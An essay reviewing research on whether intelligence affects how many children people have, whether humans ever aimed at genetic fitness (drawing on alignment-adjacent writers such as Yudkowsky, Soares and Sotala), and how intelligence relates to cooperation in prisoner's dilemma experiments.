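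### Norwegian and Swedish men

In *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023) studied 953,692 men born in Norway between 1950 and 1981. The men had taken timed tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and visual puzzles, usually at 18 or 19, and received a score on a nine-point scale. Men with high scores became fathers later but had more children overall.

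The main reason was that many of the lowest scorers had no children. Among men who had one child, higher scorers were also more likely to have a second. But among men with larger families, lower scorers were more likely to have another child. Low-scoring men were therefore more likely to have either no children or many.

To measure the overall link, Bratsberg and Rogeberg calculated the men's average score twice, counting each man once and then once for each of his children. The second average is higher if high scorers have more children. Among men born up to 1971, whose families were complete, it was higher by about half an IQ point. That would be the change between generations if every child had exactly its father's score, regardless of the mother's, which isn't so. Bratsberg and Rogeberg warn against treating the difference as a forecast.

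The link also hardly changed over time, even as contraception and legal abortion became easier to get, more women took jobs, and the average number of children men had by 40 fell from 1.9 to 1.5. Childlessness almost doubled, and it rose most among low scorers. These results for Norwegian men don't fit some researchers' prediction that a generous welfare state leads less able people to have relatively more children.

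The Swedish results are similar. Kolk and Barclay followed 779,146 men born between 1951 and 1967 who lived to at least 45. Those with the lowest scores, below about 76 in IQ terms, had 1.41 children on average. Men above the middle of the range averaged between 1.87 and 1.89, so extra intelligence made almost no difference among them. About 2% of the men attended the examination but did not take the intelligence test, probably because of a disability, and they averaged 1.0 child.

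Kolk and Barclay also compared brothers, who mostly share the same home, neighbourhood and parents' income, and found a stronger link. Compared with brothers who had middling scores, men in the lowest group had an estimated 0.56 fewer children, while men in the highest group had 0.09 more. Family background therefore can't explain the pattern. Poor health might explain some of it, because a serious illness could lower one brother's score and make it harder for him to find a partner.

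### Women and other countries

Most older research suggests that more intelligent people tend to have fewer children. Reeve, Heeney and Woodley of Menie (2018), in *A systematic review of the state of literature*, combined 17 data sets and found a correlation of −0.11 between intelligence and number of children. If that figure is right, intelligence accounts for only about 1% of the variation in family size. The correlation was stronger among women than men.

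This review and the Scandinavian registers may disagree for several reasons. The earlier research was mostly about the United States, as Retherford and Sewell noted in their study of people from Wisconsin. Much of it also counted children too early or missed people with low scores. But these faults don't explain why the link would be more negative for women, so the difference between the sexes may be real.

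The link between intelligence and number of children also seems to depend on the country and the generation. Before industrialisation, people of high status generally had more children. Kolk and Barclay suggest that in the twentieth century high-status groups were the first to adopt values that favoured small families, and the rest of society followed later. Once everyone wanted small families, money and status would again help people have the children they wanted. In Sweden, more educated women used to have fewer children than other women, but that difference has disappeared. Education isn't the same as intelligence, but this suggests that a negative link among women isn't permanent.

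Every child has one mother and one father, which limits how much the link between intelligence and number of children can differ between the sexes. If men always had children with women who scored about as high as they did, the link would be much the same for both sexes. A large difference has to come from couples whose scores differ, from people who never find a partner, or from men who have children with several women. For example, if women tend to choose men who score at least as high as they do, low-scoring men and high-scoring women will be left single most often. That would fit many of the findings, but researchers can't test it with the registers without women's scores.

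One study that included women seems to contradict the usual result. *Fertility History and Cognition in Later Life* found that older women without children scored lower on cognitive tests than those with two, and that the gap grew when the researchers adjusted for social position. But the women took these tests long after their childbearing years. Raising children may affect how well the mind ages, and an illness earlier in life could both prevent a woman from having children and lower her score at 70.

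### School, money and partners

Long schooling delays parenthood. A woman who trains as a surgeon may not feel settled until she is 35. If she wants three children, she has little time left, whereas a man in the same position could still become a father at 45. Delay can therefore lead women to have fewer children, with little effect on how many men have, even if intelligence affects family size in no other way.

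Having children can also cut schooling short. A girl who has a baby at 17 may leave school because of it, so a link between education and small families doesn't prove that education leads people to have fewer children. This affects the Scandinavian results less, because most of the men took the test before they became fathers.

Kolk and Barclay found that men with higher intelligence scores had more children at every level of education, and concluded that education doesn't explain the link. Bratsberg and Rogeberg are more cautious about such comparisons. A man with a very high score who left school at 16 is unusual. He may have been ill or had to support his parents, and whatever kept him out of university may also affect whether he has children. Comparing him with other early leavers therefore doesn't separate that effect from the effect of his intelligence.

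Income is a more likely explanation for men. In the Nordic countries, both men and women with higher incomes are more likely to have children. Elsewhere the effect may differ by sex. A well-paid woman can more easily afford a child, but she also loses more income if she has to stop work to look after it. Cheap childcare and long parental leave reduce that loss, which may be one reason the Swedish pattern differs from the older American one.

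Kolk and Barclay cite evidence that both men and women find intelligence desirable in a partner. They think higher-scoring men have more children partly because these men are more attractive as partners and have more money. Men with low scores were more likely to have children with more than one woman, so the larger families of higher-scoring men did not come from having more partners.

Other traits also matter. *The Prospective Power of Personality Factors for Family Formation and Dissolution Processes* studied Swedish men born between 1963 and 1979, whose personalities the armed forces had assessed at 17 to 20. Men with the lowest ratings for social maturity had 0.20 fewer children than men with middling ratings and the same cognitive ability. Adjusting for income and education as well reduced the gap to 0.09. So a man's ability to get on with people seems to affect how many children he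 has partly through his career, but perhaps also through his chances of finding and keeping a partner.

### Wanting children and having them

None of these counts measures whether people had the number of children they wanted. In a register of births, a woman who never wanted children looks the same as one who started trying too late.

The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa's *Intelligence and childlessness* (2014) is one of the few studies to look at whether people wanted children as well as whether they had them. It used a long-running survey of people born in Britain in 1958. More intelligent men and women were more likely to say, early in adult life, that they wanted no children, but only the more intelligent women were more likely to end up without any.

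*Intelligent women less likely to have children, study claims*, a news article, calls Kanazawa controversial and says that an earlier version of his findings appeared in a book without peer review. According to the article, 15 extra IQ points reduce a woman's desire for children by 25%. But Kveller's *Are Smart Women Less Likely to Have Babies* quotes the later paper as saying that 15 extra points lower a woman's odds of becoming a parent, rather than her desire for children, by 21% to 25%.

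A 25% fall in the odds of motherhood can mean a much smaller fall in the share of women who become mothers. If 80% of women of average intelligence become mothers, their odds are 4 to 1. Lowering those odds by 25% makes them 3 to 1, so 75% become mothers. The share among women who score 15 points higher would therefore be about five percentage points lower.

Kanazawa's results for women may support the usefulness claim, since more intelligent women more often wanted no children and more often had none. But the women who wanted no children may not be the ones who had none. Some who wanted none at 23 may have had two by 35, while others who wanted a family may never have met the right person. The results for men are harder to reconcile with the claim. More intelligent men more often said they wanted no children, but they had them about as often as other men. Perhaps they changed their minds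 or their wives persuaded them, and neither would be a failure of planning.

Kolk and Barclay report that people in rich countries say they want more children than they have, usually two or three. In the Scandinavian data, higher-scoring men are especially likely to have two or three children, while men with low scores more often have none, or five or more. If all these men wanted two or three, the higher scorers were better at getting what they wanted, as the usefulness claim predicts. But Kolk and Barclay don't know how many children the men wanted, and they say that those with few may have preferred it that way.

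A better test would be to ask people at 25 how many children they want, ask again every few years, and compare their last answers with the number they have at 50. A clever woman with no children would count as a success if she never wanted any, whether because she loved her work or because she accepted a philosophical argument against having them. One who wanted three and had one would count as a partial failure.

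### What genes add

Genetic studies can include women who never took an intelligence test. They also avoid one problem with studying education directly, because having a baby at 17 can end a girl's schooling but can't change her genes.

Kong and colleagues (2017) found that people in Iceland with more of the genetic variants linked to education have had fewer children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg report that this would imply a fall of about 0.3 IQ points per decade. They also cite British data in which people with more of the variants linked to education or cognitive ability had fewer children. Kolk and Barclay mention two conflicting American studies, one that found the same pattern in both sexes and one that found no such pattern.

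These results are compatible with the register data. The Icelandic study covered women as well as men. Its genetic variants and the Finnish genetic index for education may both partly reflect patience or a liking for school. Those traits could lead a woman to have children later, and so fewer of them, even if intelligence had no such effect. Kolk and Barclay say most of the genetic studies couldn't separate cognitive ability from education, although the Icelandic one partly did.

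Even if the Icelandic estimate is right, the predicted fall is only a tenth as large as the rise in test scores during the twentieth century. Better schools and health can easily outweigh a fall that small for a long time, though they wouldn't reverse the genetic change.

Counting children is also an incomplete measure of genetic fitness, because it ignores when people have them. Suppose one family has children at 24 and another at 30, and in both families each generation is 20% smaller than the last. After 120 years, the first family has gone through five generations and shrunk to 33% of its original size, while the second has gone through four and shrunk to 41%. So in a shrinking population, people who have children later leave more descendants than people who have the same number earlier. If each generation were 20% larger than the last, the earlier parents would be ahead. Kolk and Barclay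 point out that this favours high scorers in rich countries today, where people on average have too few children to replace themselves.

### Guppies and fruit flies

Biologists can breed animals for intelligence and see what else changes, which nobody should do with people. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, did this with a small tropical fish. Weighing a fish's brain means killing it, so they let each pair breed first, then weighed the parents' brains and bred from the offspring of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains for their body size. After two generations, the brains of the two groups differed by 9%.

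Females from the large-brained group did better at a learning task that involved numbers. But fish from the large-brained group had about 15% fewer offspring. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, which a fish could otherwise use for growth or eggs. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the experiment had shown that larger brains improve learning. Kotrschal and colleagues defended their conclusion in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*.

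Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues later tested whether larger brains help guppies survive, in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015). They put 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams and added a pike cichlid, a fish that eats guppies. After thirteen weeks, about 50% of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 44% of the small-brained ones. Brain size made no clear difference to the males' survival. The large-brained males were also more colourful. Bright colours attract females but probably attract predators too, which may have cancelled out any advantage from being cleverer.

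For females, the two effects nearly balance. If 15% more of them survive but each has 15% fewer offspring, the total number of offspring is 1.15 × 0.85, or about 98% of what it would otherwise be. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different experiments and a fish may breed before it is eaten. But it illustrates why Kotrschal and colleagues expect larger brains to be an advantage where predators are common, and smaller ones where predators are rare and food is plentiful.

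In fruit flies, better learning has a different drawback. The larvae of better learners competed badly for food in Kawecki's experiments. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, found this trade-off in several separate populations. Learning also trades off against lifespan. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Ability and Longevity*, found that flies from long-lived populations learned almost 40% less well when young. *The quick are the dead*, a study of pheasants, cites experiments in which flies bred for better learning died sooner.

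The drawbacks of greater intelligence vary between species. The pheasant study also describes male worms that survived less well after selection for learning but fathered more offspring. *What are the costs of learning* found no loss of lifespan or fertility in wasps bred to learn quickly. But the wasps gradually lost their advantage when the researchers stopped selecting for learning, which suggests that it had a small drawback. Leslie Aiello, an anthropologist who studies the drawbacks of large brains, told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the guppy result to other animals and would like to see similar work on mammals.

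We can learn little from these experiments about why a lawyer has one child. A guppy with a large brain has fewer offspring because of how its body works. The lawyer has plenty to eat and could probably have had more children, but she may have wanted only one.

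## Whether reproduction was ever a human goal

The lawyer uses her mind partly to avoid having more descendants, which is a failure only if having them was somebody's goal. Some writers would treat her as an example of intelligence working against reproduction, even if she wanted only one child, because natural selection shaped human minds by favouring whatever left more descendants.

### Four things that can come apart

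One can estimate a person's genetic fitness by counting relatives, each weighted by the share of genes they have in common. A child inherits half of each parent's genes, and a niece or nephew shares about a quarter with an aunt or uncle. These fractions count only genes that vary between people, since people share most of their DNA even with chimpanzees. A man with two children scores 2 × ½, or 1. If he saves the lives of two nieces, he adds 2 × ¼, or 0.5. A sperm donor with twenty children scores 10, even if he never meets them.

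Hardly anyone keeps track of their genetic fitness. People do want things like sex, children, and the welfare of the children they already have. Sotala (2023), in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, treats these as three separate desires, and extends the last to other people's children. Acting on all three used to raise a person's genetic fitness, so it was hard to tell which of them, or fitness itself, mattered to that person. The cases in this table separate the four, though the last case is imaginary.

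| Case | Genetic fitness | Desire for sex | Desire for children | Love for one's children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraception | Usually lowers it | Satisfies it | Delays or limits children | Can leave more time and money for them |
| Adopting an unrelated child | Does not raise it | No effect | Satisfies it for many people | Adds a child to love |
| Donating sperm | Can raise it greatly | No effect | Gives the donor no child to bring up | No effect |
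| Replacing a child's DNA while keeping the child healthy | Removes the parent's genes from that child | No effect | No effect | Satisfies it if the child benefits |

People's behaviour fits the three desires much better than it fits a wish for genetic fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), who use the case as a warning about AI, point out in *A lot of people want kids* that sperm and egg banks pay their donors. A man who wanted above all to spread his genes would pay the bank to let him donate. The payments to egg donors are weaker evidence, because donating eggs requires hormones and a minor operation. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people compete much harder for promotions than for chances to donate, and that most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children.

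Adoption is less clear evidence. Some couples go through years of fertility treatment before they consider adopting, which suggests they want more than a child to raise. They may want a genetic link, but they may also want a pregnancy, a newborn or a child who looks like them.

### Why selection didn't produce a wish for fitness

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky tries to explain why humans don't simply want genetic fitness. He thinks a creature that wanted only fitness is possible in principle. Even without a separate drive to eat, it would eat because it knew that starving animals leave no offspring. It would give up sweets once they harmed its chances of reproducing, and it would have sex only to conceive.

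Yudkowsky explains the lack of an explicit human goal of maximising genetic fitness partly by ignorance. Nobody had the idea of natural selection until the nineteenth century, or a precise idea of genetic fitness until the twentieth. A creature that tried to maximise its fitness without knowing what contributes to it would do badly. Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because wanting as many grandchildren as possible would have been a good substitute and requires no knowledge of biology.

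His explanation also depends on the order in which desires and planning evolved. Animals learned from rewards long before any of them could plan far ahead. An animal that eats sugary fruit in autumn because it likes the taste can store fat, survive the winter and mate in spring without foreseeing any of this. Selection therefore produced many separate desires, for food, sex, allies and so on, each of which tended to lead to more descendants. Yudkowsky calls them "a thousand shards of desire". When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already liked. Adding planning was a much smaller change than replacing all their desires with a single one would have been, and selection can't redesign a whole brain at once.

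Scott Alexander, in *Contra Dynomight On Sexy In-Laws*, gives the example of a man who takes cheese from his fridge because he inherited hunger and worked out for himself where to find cheese. Alexander calls donating large amounts of sperm the best strategy in evolutionary terms, but thinks humans haven't been intelligent for long enough for selection to make them want to do it.

On this account, people had no earlier wish to spread their genes, so intelligence didn't destroy one. It let them satisfy a desire without the effect that had led selection to favour that desire, as when a couple use a condom to have sex without conceiving.

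### Would parents give up their children's DNA?

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. The person keeps their personality, becomes immune to every illness and lives longer. Yudkowsky and Soares expect some parents to refuse it for their children at first, but nearly all to accept it once it is cheap and proven. They conclude that most people don't care about genetic fitness at all.

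The thought experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. A mother who accepts may care a little about passing on her DNA and much more about her daughter's health. A better test would be to offer her a replacement that neither helped nor harmed the child. If she would agree only in return for a small payment, her DNA would mean a little to her, whereas if she was indifferent, it would mean nothing.

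Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, proposes other tests. He asks whether letting children move from their biological bodies to silicon would destroy almost everything their parents valued. Someone who wanted only genetic fitness would have to say yes. He also imagines an offer to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who wanted only genetic fitness should be delighted, but most people would be horrified. These tests show that fitness isn't most people's main goal, though it could still matter to them slightly.

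Reproduction may matter a great deal to a few people. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue between Jacob Cannell and a writer who uses the name TekhneMakre, Cannell mentions men who go to great lengths to father children by sperm donation, some of whom commit serious crimes to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a handful of people may care deeply about their genes. They suspect that others only want to beat their rivals, and would compete just as hard over children who had no DNA.

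*Some humans are fitness maximizers* (2022), a reply to Soares, disputes his claim that people regularly trade fitness for other things. Its author later marked it as deprecated. One commenter objected that people may take an obvious chance to have another child, but mostly don't try to think of inventive ways to spread their genes. People do worry about what might hurt their children, as one would expect if they love them.

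### Stanovich's rebellion

In *The Robot's Rebellion*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich (2004) describes people as being in conflict with their genes. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's terms "replicators", for things that copy themselves, such as genes, and "vehicles", for the bodies that carry them. A gene succeeds only by becoming more common than its rivals. Stanovich says that humans exist because they were good vehicles for copying genes, and that genes don't exist to make copies of people. Having children also preserves little of a person's genetic make-up over time, since a fifth-generation descendant shares only about one thirty-second of it.

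Stanovich argues that humans, unlike other vehicles for genes, can understand this and choose goals of their own. *What drives the human*, Prospect's review of his book, explains that he divides the mind into a set of fast, automatic processes and a slower analytic system that can override them. He also distinguishes evolutionary rationality, or acting in ways that help one's genes, from instrumental rationality, or acting in ways that achieve one's own goals. The two often coincide, as when staying healthy lets a parent raise more children. Prospect's examples of where they differ include turning down a chocolate bar and using contraception.

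Someone who turns down chocolate resists an evolved desire, but doing so may help them stay healthy enough to have children, so it isn't necessarily a rebellion against their genes. Contraception fits Yudkowsky's account better than Stanovich's, because a couple who use a condom are using their intelligence to satisfy an evolved desire rather than overrule it.

A better example of rebellion is a woman who longs for a baby but decides not to have one after thinking about the life she wants. Another review, Metapsychology's *The Robot's Rebellion*, says that the rebellion depends on being able to ask whether one's desires are good ones to have. Whether such reflection changes people's final goals is a separate question. Even in her case, "rebellion" is a metaphor, because genes have no plans.

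### Eight billion people

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks this picture leaves out how numerous humans are. He puts their evolutionary success at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. If intelligence tended to ruin reproduction, he argues, we would expect to find the remains of other intelligent species that stopped having young and died out. He accepts that many individuals leave no children, since that is normal in most species, and judges success by the result for the species.

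The absence of such remains is weak evidence. As Mayr argued against Sagan, high intelligence seems to have evolved only once on Earth, so there may have been no other intelligent species to die out.

Several of Cannell's readers made a more basic objection, that selection favours genes that become more common than their alternatives, even if the population shrinks, and not large populations as such. Sotala gives the example of bushes that evolve trunks. Suppose each bush leaves one surviving offspring on average. The first tree leaves 1.3, because it takes light from its neighbours, while a bush surrounded by trees leaves only 0.5. Trees therefore spread until no bushes are left. By then each tree stands in the shade of others and still has to grow a trunk, so it leaves only 0.9. The numbers are invented, but they show how selection can favour trunks throughout and end with a shrinking population.

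A large population is also weak evidence of what its members want. One reader suggested measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and noted that only cattle exceed humans. Cattle are common because people breed them for food, not because cattle aim to spread their genes. Humans may likewise have become numerous mainly because they wanted food, safety and living children, and became better at getting them.

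TekhneMakre makes a similar point about technology in the dialogue with Cannell, arguing that people developed it for their own purposes and that a larger population is, for now, one of the results. TekhneMakre expects people to leave DNA behind once they can. Cannell replies that this is a prediction, and that the historical record shows only growth. He is right about the record, since human intelligence has so far come with an enormous increase in the human population. In that sense, it hasn't undermined reproduction.

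### What selection favoured

Sotala makes a different objection, that evolution never aimed at fitness. He imagines breeding 100 moths for a light colour, when 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the light version. The breeder lets all the moths with two light copies breed, three-quarters of those with one, and half of those with none. If each of these moths contributes 100 eggs or sperm to the next generation, the light version rises to 67.5%. Each light copy has left 45 copies on average and each dark one 32.5. The breeder was aiming for light moths, and these fitness values just measure how strongly he favoured them. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) defends the same view under four definitions of fitness, and holds that one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

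Natural selection also favours different traits at different times. Dark moths did better when soot blackened English cities, and light ones recovered when the air became cleaner. Some bacteria produce a toxin and its antidote. Once they have killed their rivals, making the toxin wastes energy, and once the toxin is gone, making the antidote does too. When both have disappeared, the toxin becomes useful again. Sotala therefore thinks we should look at the specific traits selection favoured in humans, which include wanting sex, wanting children and caring for them. Most people still have these desires.

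The commenter leogao answered that the changes weren't arbitrary. Birds ate the moths they could see, so moths of whichever colour was harder to see survived to breed, and that colour spread. Survival and reproduction explain both the rise of dark moths and the return of light ones. This is a good reason to describe evolution in terms of fitness, but it doesn't mean the moths or the birds were trying to achieve it.

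Sotala also thinks that writers on this subject make too much of contraception. Sex alone never produced grown children, because a baby dies if nobody cares for it. People also limited family size long before modern contraceptives. He quotes anthropologists' reports that the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births in a study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Foragers had to carry their small children and feed them for years, so they wanted few, while farmers could put children to work and wanted more. Following the economist Robin Hanson, Sotala suggests that wealth may be returning people to the foragers' preferences. In a 2022 study he cites, only 22% of people had no children and wanted none.

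But the same preference for a small family can raise or lower fitness, depending on how many children survive. Suppose a forager who gives birth every two years has ten children, and a quarter of them survive, while one who gives birth every four years has five, and 60% survive. The first raises 2.5 children on average and the second raises 3, so spacing births further apart increases fitness. In a rich country nearly all children survive, so a couple who have two children instead of six will usually raise four fewer. Sotala could be right that people's desires have hardly changed, but those desires could now leave people with far fewer descendants than they could have.

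In his reply to leogao, he largely accepts this, agreeing that people may keep doing what selection favoured even when it no longer has the effect that made selection favour it. But he rejects the stronger claim that human behaviour has become completely disconnected from what selection favoured. The many people who want children and love them are good evidence for his view.

### Whether selection will close the gap

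Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, predicts that with enough further evolution our descendants will "directly and abstractly know that they simply value more descendants". Separate desires lead to children only in suitable surroundings, whereas someone who wants descendants for their own sake can work out how to have them in new ones and can ignore a craving that no longer helps.

Hanson thinks this would happen under almost any institutions. If a government decided who could have children, for example, selection would favour people who were good at influencing it. He thinks a government powerful enough to control the whole civilisation could prevent this by stopping evolution or greatly slowing it, but that doing so would risk decay and would work only until the civilisation met aliens. He also allows that there may be conditions in which having the most descendants happens to serve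 people's other values, though those conditions might not last.

How quickly this could happen depends on how reliably children inherit the desire. Suppose 1% of people want large families and have 1.5 times as many surviving children as everyone else. If all their children share the desire, and nobody else acquires it, they will be a majority after 12 generations, or about 360 years. If enough of their children lose the desire to reduce the group's advantage from 1.5 to 1.05, becoming a majority will take 95 generations, or nearly 3,000 years.

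One of Cannell's readers expected groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, to replace those with low ones. Another replied that the differences between such groups are more cultural than biological, and that outside influence can change a culture much faster than selection can change genes.

Selection could also raise birth rates without producing the abstract desire that Hanson predicts. People might inherit a stronger love of babies or a dislike of contraception, which would be more "shards" like the old ones. Hanson answers that a general desire for descendants works better when conditions vary, which is plausible if they keep changing quickly. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people today have a jumble of desires they understand poorly. He adds that someone may decide not to care about having the most descendants, but must then accept that people like them will become rarer.

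### Evolution's goal or the person's

By the end of the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre no longer thought it made sense to call humans misaligned with evolution. An employee who spends the company's money on himself works against what his employers want, but humans can't do the same to evolution, which is not an agent and wants nothing. Soares also accepts that evolution can't want anything. TekhneMakre instead proposes the term "selection-misaligned" for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that tries to achieve another.

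In this sense, the claim that intelligence undermines reproduction still holds. Selection favoured certain human desires because they led to descendants, and people now use their intelligence to satisfy many of those desires without producing descendants. This is compatible with a large population and with most parents loving their children, and it may be temporary if Hanson is right.

The claim is much weaker if the goal has to be the person's own. Contraception serves both goals of a couple who want to have sex but don't want a baby, and it is one of the clearest examples of intelligence helping people get what they want. Intelligence also helps the rare man who does want to spread his genes, since he can work out that donating to a sperm bank will give him more children than taking a second wife.

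Intelligence can undermine a person's own wish for children if it helps her pursue other goals that leave too little time for them. A surgeon who wants three children, for example, may end up with fewer because of the long training that got her the career she wanted. Better planning might have led her to start having children earlier, or it might have shown her at 25 that she would probably have to compromise on either her career or the size of her family.

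## Intelligence and helping others

A surgeon who has one child instead of three may save hundreds of other people's children. She may care about them, or she may mainly want the salary and the respect of her colleagues, but either way the number she saves depends on how well she operates. Wanting to help, cooperating for gain and being effective at helping don't always occur together, and intelligence may affect each differently.

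The usefulness claim predicts that more intelligent people will be better at helping when they want to, and better at seeing when cooperation will benefit them, but not that they will want to help more. Most studies measure prosocial behaviour, which mixes all three.

### Kant on mutual aid

Bostrom's five goals don't include helping others, but one of Kant's arguments might justify adding it. In the *Groundwork*, Kant imagines a man who is doing well, sees other people struggling and decides not to help them. Kant objects that this man can't consistently want everyone to live by the same rule, because he may one day need help himself. On a common interpretation, which Sharadin describes, the argument applies to any agent with limited strength and knowledge, whatever its goals. For example, someone who might break a leg has a reason to want helpful people around her.

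Sharadin counts this among several hopeful uses of the idea that agents with different goals share some reasons. John Rawls, for example, argued that people negotiating principles of justice would all want certain basic goods, whatever else they wanted.

But wanting helpful neighbours doesn't by itself give someone a reason to help others. A miser, for example, would like to live among generous people. Kant bases the reason to help on a moral principle, that we should act only on rules we could want everyone to follow. Someone who cares only about their own goals needs a more practical reason, such as the risk that neighbours will refuse to help people who never help anyone.

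Suppose that a family spends one day a year helping to mend other people's roofs. Each year it has a 10% chance of needing help with its own roof, and that help would save it 20 days' work. If the village helps only those who take part, taking part saves the family 0.1 × 20 = 2 days a year on average, twice the time it spends. A landowner with her own builders might save only 5 days if the neighbours came, so taking part would save her half a day a year on average, less than the day she would spend.

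Kant's argument gives an agent no instrumental reason to help anyone if the agent is so powerful that it never needs help. Bostrom's machine that calculates the digits of pi becomes such an agent once it can do better without people.

No human is so powerful that they never need others. Even a dictator needs guards, doctors and cooks he can trust, and he will grow weaker with age. An agent that is powerful now but might be weak later has some reason to keep others willing to help, although it could instead put that effort into making sure it never becomes weak. Intelligence may help people see how much they depend on others, but it may also make them less dependent.

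### The arithmetic of cooperation

Researchers often use a game called the prisoner's dilemma to study cooperation for gain. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the first player's points, and swapping the two players' choices gives the second player's.

| First player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
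| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gets 5 points instead of 3 if her partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if her partner defects. A player who cares only about her own points should therefore defect, whatever she expects her partner to do. If both players reason this way, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

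Now suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another round with the same partner. The partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A player who defects immediately gets 5 points now and 1 in each later round, so she can expect

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or when δ, the chance of another round, is at least 1/2. At 50%, both earn 6 points. At 75%, cooperating earns 12 and defecting 8. At 25%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting about 5.3.

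A selfish player who thinks ahead should cooperate with a regular partner and defect against someone she will never meet again. More intelligence could therefore make her treat regular partners better and one-time partners worse, without changing how much she cares about anyone.

Thinking ahead can also destroy cooperation. If both players know which round will be the last, neither has a selfish reason to cooperate in it. Since both will defect in the last round, they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Two players who don't think so far ahead may each score more points.

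The calculation also assumes that the player knows her partner's strategy. Suppose there is a 75% chance of another round each time, and she thinks her partner may always defect. If she cooperates until her partner cheats her and defects from then on, she can expect 12 points against a partner who does the same and 3 against one who always defects. If she defects from the start, she can expect 8 and 4. Starting with cooperation therefore gains her 4 points or loses her 1, so even a player with foresight has reason to try it only if she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that her partner will cooperate too.

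### Colleges and laboratories

Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. Jones suggests that more intelligent groups are more patient and perceptive. But universities with high scores also tend to have richer students, who may have grown up in places where trusting people was safer. Although the result held up under several statistical checks, university averages can't separate these influences.

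In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) dealt with this problem by creating the groups themselves. Students at the University of Warwick took a test of visual puzzles and came back two days later to play in sessions of either high or low scorers. The researchers didn't tell the students how they had chosen the groups, and hardly any guessed. The students played anonymously for 45 minutes, with a new partner for each game and a 75% chance after each round that the game would continue. Each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other got 12.

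High and low scorers cooperated about equally often at first. The high scorers then learned to cooperate in 80% to 90% of their choices, while the low scorers stayed at about 40%.

The high scorers don't seem to have been kinder than the low scorers. When Proto and colleagues asked people afterwards why they had cooperated, the two groups were about equally likely to agree that it felt right or made them feel nice. More agreeable people cooperated more, but the effect wore off. When the chance of another round was only 50%, both groups cooperated rarely, apart from one unusual session of high scorers.

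The low rate in the shorter games is surprising given these payoffs. Defecting against a cooperative partner gains only 2 points, so by the same calculation as before, cooperation is worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is at least 8%. But players also had to trust strangers. Opening with cooperation was worthwhile if a player thought her partner was at least 16% likely to respond in kind in the longer games, or at least 38% likely in the shorter ones. Perhaps the high scorers expected their partners to be less trustworthy than that.

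Much of the gap in the longer games arose because low scorers were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. This mistake gained them 2 points but often ended a profitable partnership. Proto and colleagues compare it to "goal neglect", in which someone can state a rule correctly and still fail to follow it. They also tested a game in which abandoning a cooperative partner brought an immediate loss, so there was no temptation to resist, and the two groups cooperated equally well. These results are good evidence for the usefulness claim, because everyone was playing for money and the high scorers were better at sticking to a plan that earned it.

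Other people benefited too. In sessions that mixed high and low scorers, cooperation rose over time in both groups, and the overall rate was not significantly lower than in sessions of high scorers. Playing in a session of low scorers instead reduced a person's earnings by about 3 points a round, whatever their own score. High scorers did not appear to exploit the others. If anything, they were quicker to punish defection, which may have taught their partners to cooperate.

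The benefit of mixing people of different intelligence may depend on their not knowing who is more intelligent. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players became less trusting of less intelligent partners (*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*). In another game, where each player preferred a different way of coordinating, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome.

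These experiments also involve pairs of people who can punish each other directly, so they are a poor guide to problems such as antibiotic resistance, where nobody can retaliate against a particular antibiotic user.

### When there is no second round

If intelligent people cooperated only because it benefited them, they should be less generous in games where nobody can reward or punish them later. *In Search of Homo economicus* (Yamagishi et al., 2014) reports that 31 of 446 residents of fairly wealthy Tokyo suburbs behaved like the purely selfish agents of economic theory. Over several rounds of economic games, these 31 always kept all the money the experimenters gave them, leaving none for their partners. They had high IQs and made decisions deliberately. PsyPost quotes the researchers as saying that these people were less impulsive than even those who consistently cooperated.

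This shows that very selfish people tend to be clever, but most clever people in the sample were not very selfish. Even if all 31 had scored in the top half of the sample, they would have made up only 14% of that half. The other 86% would have left something for their partners at least once.

In *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*, Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) offer an evolutionary explanation for this finding. Human brains evolved among people who would usually meet again, so cooperating with an anonymous stranger in a laboratory may be a habit suited to those repeated encounters. On this view, more intelligent players are quicker to notice that they won't meet the other player again and that defecting is safe.

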